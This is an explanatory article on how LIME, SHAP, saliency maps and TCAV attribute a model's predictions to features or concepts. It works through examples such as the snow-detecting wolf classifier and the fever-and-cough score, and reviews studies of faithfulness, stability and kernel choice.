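# LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and TCAV: how four ways of explaining a model's predictions work, and how much each tells a person

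## What these explanations are, and two ways to judge them

LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and TCAV are four methods for explaining the predictions of a trained machine-learning model. Each assigns numbers to things the model's output depends on: the words of a review, the columns of a table, the pixels of a photograph, or a property such as "striped". They appeared between 2013 and 2017. When the numbers are for parts of the input, researchers call the result a feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count attribution among the main ways people now deal with complex predictive models.

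### A classifier, its logits and its gradient

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its makers show it labelled examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, studied learned from 1.2 million photographs with 1,000 possible labels. A colour photograph enters such a network as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Layers of arithmetic transform the list, and the intermediate results are the network's activations. At the end comes one raw score per class, the logit. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

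$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports that Google's Inception network, given a photograph of a dog with a guitar, assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". Softmax computes these probabilities by exponentiating each class's score, or logit, and dividing by the same sum, so the two guitar logits differ by ln(0.32/0.24), or about 0.29. It matters whether an explanation is about the probability or the logit, because the probability of "electric guitar" can rise when only the logit for "Labrador" has fallen. Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits for this reason.

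The gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which an output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the guitar logit by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 such rates, and one backward pass through the network gives all of them. A different picture has a different gradient, even for the same class.

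In a table, the features (the individual parts of a model's input) are columns. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses the Adult dataset, which holds records of 15,682 people, with columns such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Each person is labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. With two classes, a single logit is enough. If a network gives a 45-year-old clerk who works 50 hours a week a logit of 0.8, that corresponds to a probability of 0.69. A gradient of 0.03 for weekly hours then means that one more hour would raise the logit to about 0.83, but it is a poor guide to what would happen at 20 hours. A gradient for occupation means very little, because a person's occupation can't change by a small amount.

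Some methods instead estimate what the model would predict without a feature. Every person has an age and every part of a photograph has a colour, so these methods have to replace the feature's value with something else, such as a grey patch, the average age, or the ages of other people in the data. This replacement is called the baseline, and different baselines can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

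### Why people want explanations after training

A simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. But many tasks are too complex for simple models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that ordinary reviews use too many different words for a short list of rules to judge their sentiment accurately. Simple types of model are not always easy to understand either. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. So people train whatever predicts well and explain it afterwards, which is usually called post-hoc explanation.

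One purpose of an explanation is to help a person decide whether to act on a particular prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use what they know about flu to accept or reject the prediction.

Another use of explanations is to find faults in the model. Lipton describes a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. Testing accuracy on held-out records would not expose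 the fault, because those records contain the same pattern, but a list of what the prediction depends on would show, alarmingly, that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

People also have to choose between models, and they don't always want the more accurate one. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a recommender that scores better in testing because it favours clickbait, which may drive readers away in the long run.

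All of these depend on the word "trust", which Lipton is right to question. If trust only meant confidence that a model is usually accurate, measuring accuracy would be enough and nobody would need explanations. People want explanations because of what accuracy doesn't measure. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need arises from problems nobody can fully specify. No one can list every situation a self-driving car might meet, for example, or every way a lender might discriminate. By this reasoning, a machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its task can be fully specified.

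### The four methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near a single input, and uses this simple model, called the surrogate, as the explanation. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one prediction among the features, crediting each with the average change it makes to the prediction across all possible orders of adding the features. A saliency map, in its original form, scores each pixel by the size of the gradient of the model's output with respect to that pixel. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which scores how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a whole class such as "zebra".

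| Method | What receives a score | What the explanation covers | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words, table columns or image patches | One prediction | Outputs only |
| SHAP | Input features | One prediction | Outputs only in the general version; faster versions use the internals of particular kinds of model |
| Saliency map | Pixels | One prediction | The gradient at the input |
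| TCAV | A concept | All examples of a class | Activations at a chosen layer, and the gradient there |

TCAV differs from the other three methods because it explains predictions using a concept, such as "striped", rather than parts of the input. The user defines the concept by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped things. These examples need not come from the training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's labels. A TCAV score is one number for a class, so it does not identify any part of a picture.

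An explanation of one prediction is local, and an explanation of a model's behaviour over a class or dataset is global. Doshi-Velez and Kim link them to different needs. An applicant whose loan a bank has refused wants the reasons for that decision, while someone checking the bank's model for bias wants to know how it behaves in general. Local explanations are hard to generalise from, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently from one input to the next. In "This is not bad", an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "bad" can help push a classifier towards "positive", though in most reviews it would do the opposite. Local explanations can therefore contradict each other even when each is correct. Kim and colleagues raise a related worry about pictures. If the ears are brighter in one cat's saliency map than in another's, there is no obvious way to tell how important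 ears are to the class "cat". A score for the whole "zebra" class, in turn, doesn't explain the model's prediction for any one picture of a zebra.

The last column of the table shows the access each method needs, which determines who can use it. LIME and the general version of SHAP only query the model. They alter the input, often thousands of times, and record the output, so an outsider can use them on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. They also work on a forest of decision trees, which has no useful gradient. Saliency maps and TCAV need access to the network's internals, but they are faster and don't run the model on strange inputs with pieces missing.

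### Two meanings of "strength"

Calling one explanation stronger than another may mean that it justifies more conclusions about the model, or that people can do more after seeing it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

People tend to conclude more from a score than it supports. If SHAP gives the clerk's weekly hours a score of +0.4, then hours contribute 0.4 to the difference between this output and the baseline output, given the way SHAP fills in missing features. Sarpong and Commey collect statements from published applied work that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. In the clerk's case, such statements would be that the long hours *caused* the prediction, that one more hour would add another 0.4, and that hours matter more than a feature such as age to what people earn in reality. *Feature salience* (2026) describes another habit, common among developers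 as well as users, of drawing conclusions about the data from scores that come from the model. They assume that a highly scored feature must carry information about the task, so that the bright part of an image must contain whatever distinguishes the classes.

An explanation might help a person catch a wrong prediction, pick the better of two models, or delete a column of data that should never have been there. Finding out whether it does requires testing it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank the evidence by how close it comes to real use. The best evidence comes from experts doing their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses, followed by lay people on simplified tasks, and then formal measures with no people involved. The formal measures are much cheaper. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sees a missing link between the technical problems that explanation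 methods solve and the work practitioners hope to do with them. She cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions, though a gradient may not be enough to do that.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing about it would prompt the judge to doubt it.

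A set of artificial images illustrates the difference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted items of clothing onto unrelated photographs. In one version, they also added a coloured square in the upper-left corner that matched the correct label in up to 95% of training images. The square is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but will not do so where people use the model. If a network relied on the square alone, an explanation of its prediction "boot" might still highlight the boot and not the corner. Viewers would probably find that explanation convincing, yet painting over the boot would leave the logit unchanged, while changing the square would change the prediction. A faithful explanation would highlight the corner, which looks empty, and a viewer might well mistake this for a malfunction.

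Training can also create such a mismatch. Some developers train networks to produce explanations that agree with human annotations, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a network can learn to do this while still using the shortcut.

Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the parts of the input that human annotators marked as relevant doesn't test faithfulness either, because if a model is wrong, or right by luck, a faithful explanation should disagree with the annotators.

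It is hard to say what to compare an explanation with instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't directly observe a model's decision process, so they rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Strictly speaking, anyone with the model's files can inspect every multiplication, but nobody has an agreed account of all those multiplications in human terms. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and finding one counterexample after another teaches little. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

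### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on inputs they have not seen it handle. Lipton uses the word in an older, stricter sense, for a model small enough for a person to work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. Hase and Bansal distinguish two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input, such as the same clerk working 20 hours a week.

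The correct answer in these tasks is whatever the model does, mistakes included. Simulatability therefore measures how well a person can predict the model, which is different from how well a doctor diagnoses patients. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which a human must reconstruct the output. The paper also points out that the two can differ greatly. For example, a printout of all the model's internal weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless to a reader.

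Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system with the opposite problem. Its explanations are extremely helpful to users, but everything they indicate about which words mattered to the model is false. The system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible. In a task with two possible answers, they could get every answer right by following the model when words are highlighted and choosing the other answer when punctuation is.

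The invented system could also pass a careless simulation test. Someone who sees that a film review is favourable and that the highlights are on commas can work out that the model classified it as unfavourable. The same person would lose that advantage on a new review shown without highlights, because they have learned nothing about how the model classifies reviews.

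## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction, and the classifier that recognised snow

A network with millions of internal numbers may still behave simply around one input. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a winding boundary between two classes. No straight line can follow the whole boundary, but one can follow it fairly well near any single point. LIME is a way of looking for such a line by running the model on altered copies of the input.

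### The algorithm

The user first decides which parts of the input LIME can switch off. In a text these are usually the words. In a photograph they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which a segmentation program marks out. The model may work with something different, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation will mention only the chosen parts. LIME writes the original input as a row of ones, $x'$, with a one for each part, and an altered copy as a row $z'$, with zeros for the missing parts.

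Next, LIME makes several thousand copies of the input, each with a random number of randomly chosen parts missing. Some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty. LIME deletes missing words from text and paints missing image patches grey. For tables, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing a column's value with one drawn from a suitable distribution, or with a fixed reference value. LIME then runs each copy $z$ through the model and records $f(z)$, the probability of the class it is explaining.

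Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. An exponential kernel sets their weights:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a measure of distance, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as the original, and a copy at twice that distance counts 2% as much.

The surrogate is a formula that adds up one weight for each part still present:

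$$g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$$

(Ribeiro and colleagues write it without the constant $w_0$, which makes the example below easier to follow.) A good surrogate has a small weighted squared loss, meaning that its values stay close to the model's outputs, above all on the copies nearest the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The full objective adds a penalty $\Omega(g)$ for complexity and picks the best surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models:

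$$\min_{g \in G}\;\big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\big]$$

For text and images, the penalty is zero if at most $K$ weights differ from zero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to $K$ words or patches. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would mean comparing too many combinations. LIME instead selects $K$ parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then fits the weights that make up the explanation by ordinary least squares.

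Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes. In the photograph of the dog with the guitar, the patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

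### Snow and ears

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, one showing snow and the other an animal's ears, and LIME tries every combination. The last column gives the kernel weights for $\sigma = 1$, with distance measured between the rows of ones and zeros.

| Snow | Ears | Model's score for "wolf" | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.9 | 1 |
| Kept | Grey | 0.8 | 0.37 |
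| Grey | Kept | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The formula $0.1 + 0.7 \times \text{snow} + 0.1 \times \text{ears}$ reproduces all four scores, so LIME gives snow a weight of 0.7 and ears a weight of 0.1. With $K = 1$, the explanation would include only snow. A person who sees these weights has reason to suspect that the model recognises snow rather than wolves.

The kernel makes no difference here, because the formula fits perfectly. The kernel matters when the two patches interact. Suppose the model, which was not trained on blank grey pictures, gave one a score of 0.5 instead of 0.1. No sum of two weights and a constant can now match all four scores, and the best fit depends on $\sigma$. If all four pictures count equally, snow gets 0.5 and ears get −0.1. At $\sigma = 1$ the weights are 0.59 and −0.01, and with a very narrow kernel they return to 0.7 and 0.1. So, depending on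 $\sigma$, the ears can count as evidence for a wolf, as evidence against one, or as almost nothing, while the model stays the same. When all four pictures count equally, the formula also gives the untouched photograph a score of 0.8, though the model's score is 0.9.

A real photograph may have 40 patches and so about a trillion combinations. LIME can only sample a few thousand of them, so its explanation depends partly on chance.

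### The tests of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs so that no prediction used more than ten words. On average, LIME identified over 90% of the words a model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

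This is direct evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful to the model, but the test conditions favoured LIME. The models used no more words than the explanations could list, and the test measured only whether LIME identified the right words, not whether it gave them the right weights.

The next experiments used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier told them apart with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6%. To see which would do better in the real world, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The first classifier scored 57.3% on these pages and the second scored 69.0%.

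People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each person saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words per explanation. The posts were either random or chosen by a procedure called submodular pick, which repeatedly adds the post whose explanation covers the most important words not yet shown. Each version of the experiment had 100 people. People in every version did well at identifying the better classifier, and those who saw LIME explanations of the selected posts did best. Choosing by test accuracy would have led them to the worse classifier. However, people who saw explanations from the simpler word-removal method also did well, and no group judged the posts without any explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the highlighting added.

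In another task, people improved the worse classifier by marking words for it to ignore. Ten people began, and two more rounds built on their work, producing 250 retrained classifiers. The three rounds took just under eleven minutes of work per classifier. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the participants did not know existed. This may be the most convincing of the 2016 results with people, because it measured accuracy on new data rather than opinions. But it too lacked a comparison group that chose words to remove without LIME's help.

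### Husky or wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student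 had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

The study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look, because the same students answered both times and no control group looked at the photographs again without explanations. Being asked the same questions twice may also have made the students suspect that they had missed something the first time. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 12 to 25, but nobody can say how much of it came from LIME. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students judged only a bad classifier, and the explanations might have lowered their trust in a good one as well. Unlike participants in later experiments, the students also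 didn't have to predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph.

### Cutting up the picture

Snow usually covers a large area, so almost any way of dividing the photograph will leave some patches of pure snow, but a smaller shortcut is easier to miss. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used a collection of scanned documents in which many pages carry an identification code that reveals the document's type. Earlier research had found that networks trained on this collection become much less accurate when the codes are hidden.

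Telnoff and colleagues trained a network on 320,000 of these pages and explained its predictions using different kinds of patches. With the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text as patches, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. They then explained those 15 predictions again using patches from SLIC, a standard program for dividing up photographs. The code ranked in the top five on only 5 of the pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Someone who checked the network with SLIC patches would probably have missed the fault. The text-box results agree with what happens when the codes are hidden, though they don't prove that the network relied on the code on each of the 15 pages.

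The choice of patches also affected LIME's performance on other measures. In the table below, agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page, where 1 means that the patches are ranked in the same order every time. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting a constant.

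| Patches | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (standard for photographs) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC (standard for photographs) | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 squares | 0.975 | 0.508 |

The plain grid gave the most repeatable explanations, although its squares cut across the text. Finer grids gave less repeatable ones, so part of the benefit seems to come from having fewer patches rather than patches that make sense to a reader.

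Greying out patches, whether one or twenty at a time, will never reveal that a model relies on a property of the whole picture, such as its tone. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

### Pictures with holes in them

A photograph with half its patches painted grey looks unlike anything the network was trained on, so the output may reflect how the network handles grey patches more than how it uses snow. Tables have a similar problem, because replacing the values in each column independently can produce impossible people, such as a five-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

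The choice of baseline also affects LIME's explanations, as Tan, Tian and Li point out in *GLIME* (2023). If LIME blacks out the patches it removes, a patch that was already black doesn't change, so it can look unimportant even if the network depends on it.

Several variants try to make the copies more realistic, either by preserving the dependencies between features or by generating the copies with another neural network. One version of GLIME avoids the problem by adding a little random noise to the input instead of removing parts of it. However, it then measures how the output responds to small disturbances, much as a gradient does, rather than what the network would predict if the snow were gone.

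### Different runs, different answers

Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same prediction can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on each of several inputs and found that the top three features could vary from run to run. But for a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the same features, including race and age, came up consistently over 50 runs. Zhang and colleagues take that consistency as a reason to trust the explanations, though a method can also make the same mistake every time.

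For photographs, Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the kernel. In the version of LIME that they analyse, each patch has an even chance of being kept, and the default kernel width is 0.25. With 20 patches, a typical copy has ten missing and gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A copy with only one missing gets about $10^{-7}$, and copies with at most one missing turn up only about twice in 100,000. With weights this small, the data have almost no influence on the fit. Instead, a penalty in the software pulls all the simple model's weights towards zero, and the order of the patches is left to chance.

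Researchers ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared the top 20 patches from each run. Even with more than 2,000 copies per run, the overlap score was about 0.4, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their 20 patches. The $R^2$ was close to zero.

*GLIME* proposes drawing copies in proportion to their kernel weights, so that every copy counts equally. In theory this gives the same explanation as LIME with far fewer copies, and in the experiments 200 to 400 were enough for stable results. That stability is hard to interpret at the default kernel width. By the paper's formula, each patch would stay with a probability of about 0.9999999, so nearly every copy would be the untouched photograph, and runs could agree simply because they had almost no altered copies to compare. Wider kernels avoid this problem, and with them the new method still needed fewer copies than LIME.

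Ten people also rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding of correctly classified pictures. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. This suggests that GLIME's explanations are more plausible to people, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful to the model.

LIME is steadier on tables, which usually have fewer parts than photographs. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran it repeatedly on eight tabular datasets and found an average similarity between runs of 0.980 to 0.999, where 1 means the weights always keep the same proportions. LIME did less well in a stricter test by Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), described in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets and counted how many of the top features had a dependable order.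 When the model being explained was a random forest, SHAP beat LIME on every input in two datasets, and LIME matched or beat SHAP on 36% of inputs in the third and 16% in the fourth.

These results are compatible because large weights dominate the similarity score that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use, so the smaller ones can change order without affecting it much. A user can probably rely on the one or two largest weights in a table to reappear in the next run, but not on whether a feature ranks fourth or sixth.

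Other variants remove the randomness or test for it. One uses a fixed rule to choose real records from the training data, so every run gives the same answer, but those records may be too far from the input to show how the model behaves near it. Another keeps adding copies until the selection of features passes a statistical test for stability, which can take much longer.

### How near is near?

LIME is meant to describe the model near one input, but the method doesn't define how near. For tables, the default kernel width is $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of columns. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that this is too wide to count as local. They measured how much LIME's surrogate differed from the model at six widths, on five datasets and with three kinds of classifier. For a neural network trained on a table of wines with 13 columns, the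 typical error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at the default width of about 2.7. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so the typical error at the default width was about half the scale, which makes the surrogate a very poor guide to the model.

However, a narrower kernel can also increase the error. For a simple probabilistic classifier on records of liver patients, the error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.025 at the default width. There may be no width that suits every model, or even every input to one model.

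The width can also change which features appear. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data with eight features and divided it into six regions, with different features deciding the label in each. LIME tended to pick the features that defined the regions, and often missed those that mattered inside the region it was explaining. When they drew the copies ten times closer to one input, LIME picked the three features that mattered there. Both explanations are arguably correct, since one describes the broad structure of the data and the other describes the input's immediate surroundings. But a user who accepts the default settings can't tell which one they are looking at.

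Some variants search for a kernel width that balances a good fit against stable results. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but replaces the kernel with weights derived from Shapley values.

### When a straight line doesn't fit

A surrogate can have nearly the same weights on every run and still describe the model badly. On the eight tables where LIME's weights hardly changed between runs, its $R^2$ ranged from 0.243 to 0.886. Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw that no linear formula will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. This takes almost no extra work, and it helps the user interpret the weights, since a weight of 0.7 means much less when the $R^2$ is 0.24.

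An obvious way to improve the fit is to use a more flexible surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a decision tree with softened branches, which they fine-tune like a small neural network. It fitted better than the linear formula on seven of the eight tables. On California house prices the $R^2$ rose from 0.297 to 0.960, but on house prices in Ames, Iowa, it fell from 0.865 to 0.713. The tree was also less stable, most clearly on images of handwritten digits, where the similarity between runs fell from 0.980 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation, but that is little help to someone who runs the method once.

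Shrestha and colleagues combine two changes to LIME. They draw the copies from a ball around the input, and they fit a formula whose slopes can change at certain values, so that working hours could matter up to 40 a week but not beyond. Together, the two changes cut the average error by 64.8% compared with LIME. An earlier method that changes the sampling but still fits a straight line cut it by 47%, so much of the gain doesn't require a more complicated explanation.

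LIME's formula may not match the model's output even at the input it is meant to explain, as the 0.8 in the snow example showed. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that this happens systematically. Their method forces the formula to match the model at that input while using only a few features. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation adds 11 points for a short credit history and subtracts 3 for a low debt ratio, which gives exactly 8. Their explanations also did better than LIME's on another measure. Among altered inputs that an explanation scored the same, the model's outputs stayed closer to the original prediction.

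Some disputes over what LIME should report would remain even with more copies and a better fit. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, describe a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. They argue that for an input where feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 play no part and should get no credit. LIME can give them credit anyway, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact, because some of the altered copies change the sign of feature 6, and the model uses features 3 and 4 for those copies.

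Whether crediting features 3 and 4 is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. It is misleading if feature 6 is far below zero. But if feature 6 is only just negative, a small change would make features 3 and 4 matter, and a user might well want to know about them. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping inputs for which the same features matter, then measuring a feature's importance by how much worse the predictions for that group become without it. This gives steadier results, but everyone in a group receives the same explanation.

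## SHAP: a prediction divided among its features, and the sickness score

LIME requires someone to choose a kernel, and that choice can determine whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. Lundberg and Lee hoped to make the choice unnecessary. They listed properties that any sensible division of a prediction among its features should have, and argued that only the Shapley value has them all. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together.

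### Averaging over every order

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain the Shapley value in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is the difference between the profit with them and the profit without them, but this difference depends on who else is there. If two people can do the same job, the first to arrive adds a lot and the second adds very little. An employee's Shapley value is the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every possible order in which the employees could arrive.

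In an explanation, the features take the place of the employees. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly those features come before $i$.

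Lundberg and Lee's example is a model that uses two symptoms, fever and cough, to score how sick a patient is. A patient with only one symptom scores 5, a patient with both scores 2, and a patient with neither scores 0. These scores make little medical sense, but the two symptoms interact strongly, and explanation methods tend to disagree when features interact this way.

For a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the score from 0 to 5 if it is counted first, a change of +5. If cough is counted first, fever then lowers the score from 5 to 2, a change of −3. Fever's share of the score is the average of these changes, +1. Cough's share, calculated the same way, is also +1, and the two shares add up to the patient's score of 2.

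### Three properties, and a fourth

Lundberg and Lee call their first property local accuracy. The values, plus the output with no features present, must add up to the output for the input in question:

$$f(x) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_i \phi_i$$

LIME can violate this, as it did when its formula gave the snow photograph 0.8 and the model gave it 0.9.

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get zero credit. For example, a word that doesn't occur in a review should get no credit for the review's score. Missingness doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero even when it is present. That is a stronger property, and the two are easy to confuse.

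Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its value is not lower in the second. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) gives an example with two small decision trees in which three standard measures of importance fail this requirement. Cough has a larger effect in the second tree, but all three measures give it a lower score there.

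According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. An additive explanation has one number for each feature plus a constant, like LIME's surrogate. They based the theorem on a 1985 one by the game theorist Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features that always add the same amount must get the same value. Lundberg and Lee assumed symmetry in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but dropped it in 2017 because they thought it followed from consistency.

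*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that Lundberg and Lee's three properties don't guarantee equal credit for features that play identical parts in a model. The counterexample is a method that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the amount the score falls when it is removed. Suppose fever always goes first. Removing it raises the patient's score from 2 to 5, so fever gets −3. Removing cough then lowers the score from 5 to 0, so cough gets +5. These values add up to 2, and the method has all three properties, but the two symptoms get very different values even though they play identical parts in the model.

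Van Batenburg proves that Shapley values are the only solution if symmetry is restored as a fourth required property and the conditions apply only to features present in the input. He also corrects the formula in the 2017 paper, which could give values that didn't add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey still give the version of the theorem with three properties.

A user might have good reason to reject symmetry if one feature causes another, because it may make sense to credit the cause for effects that pass through the other feature. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a variant, asymmetric Shapley values, that leaves out feature orders that conflict with a known causal diagram. In most applications, though, nobody has such a diagram.

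### LIME on the same patient

Suppose LIME explains the same patient's score, giving a weight of 1 to the case with both symptoms, 0.5 to each case with one symptom removed, and 0.25 to the case with both removed. The last column shows the scores from the best-fitting formula, $3.56 - 0.33 \times \text{fever} - 0.33 \times \text{cough}$.

| Fever | Cough | Score | Weight in the fit | LIME's formula |
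|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | 2.89 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.25 | 3.56 |

LIME gives each symptom −1/3, while SHAP gives each +1. Both numbers are averages of the same two effects. Fever raises the score by 5 when there is no cough and lowers it by 3 when there is one. SHAP weights these effects equally, so fever gets $(5 - 3)/2 = 1$. LIME gives the −3 twice as much weight because cases with a cough are closer to this patient, so fever gets $(5 - 3 - 3)/3 = -1/3$. A narrower kernel would move LIME's value towards −3, and equal weights would move it to +1.

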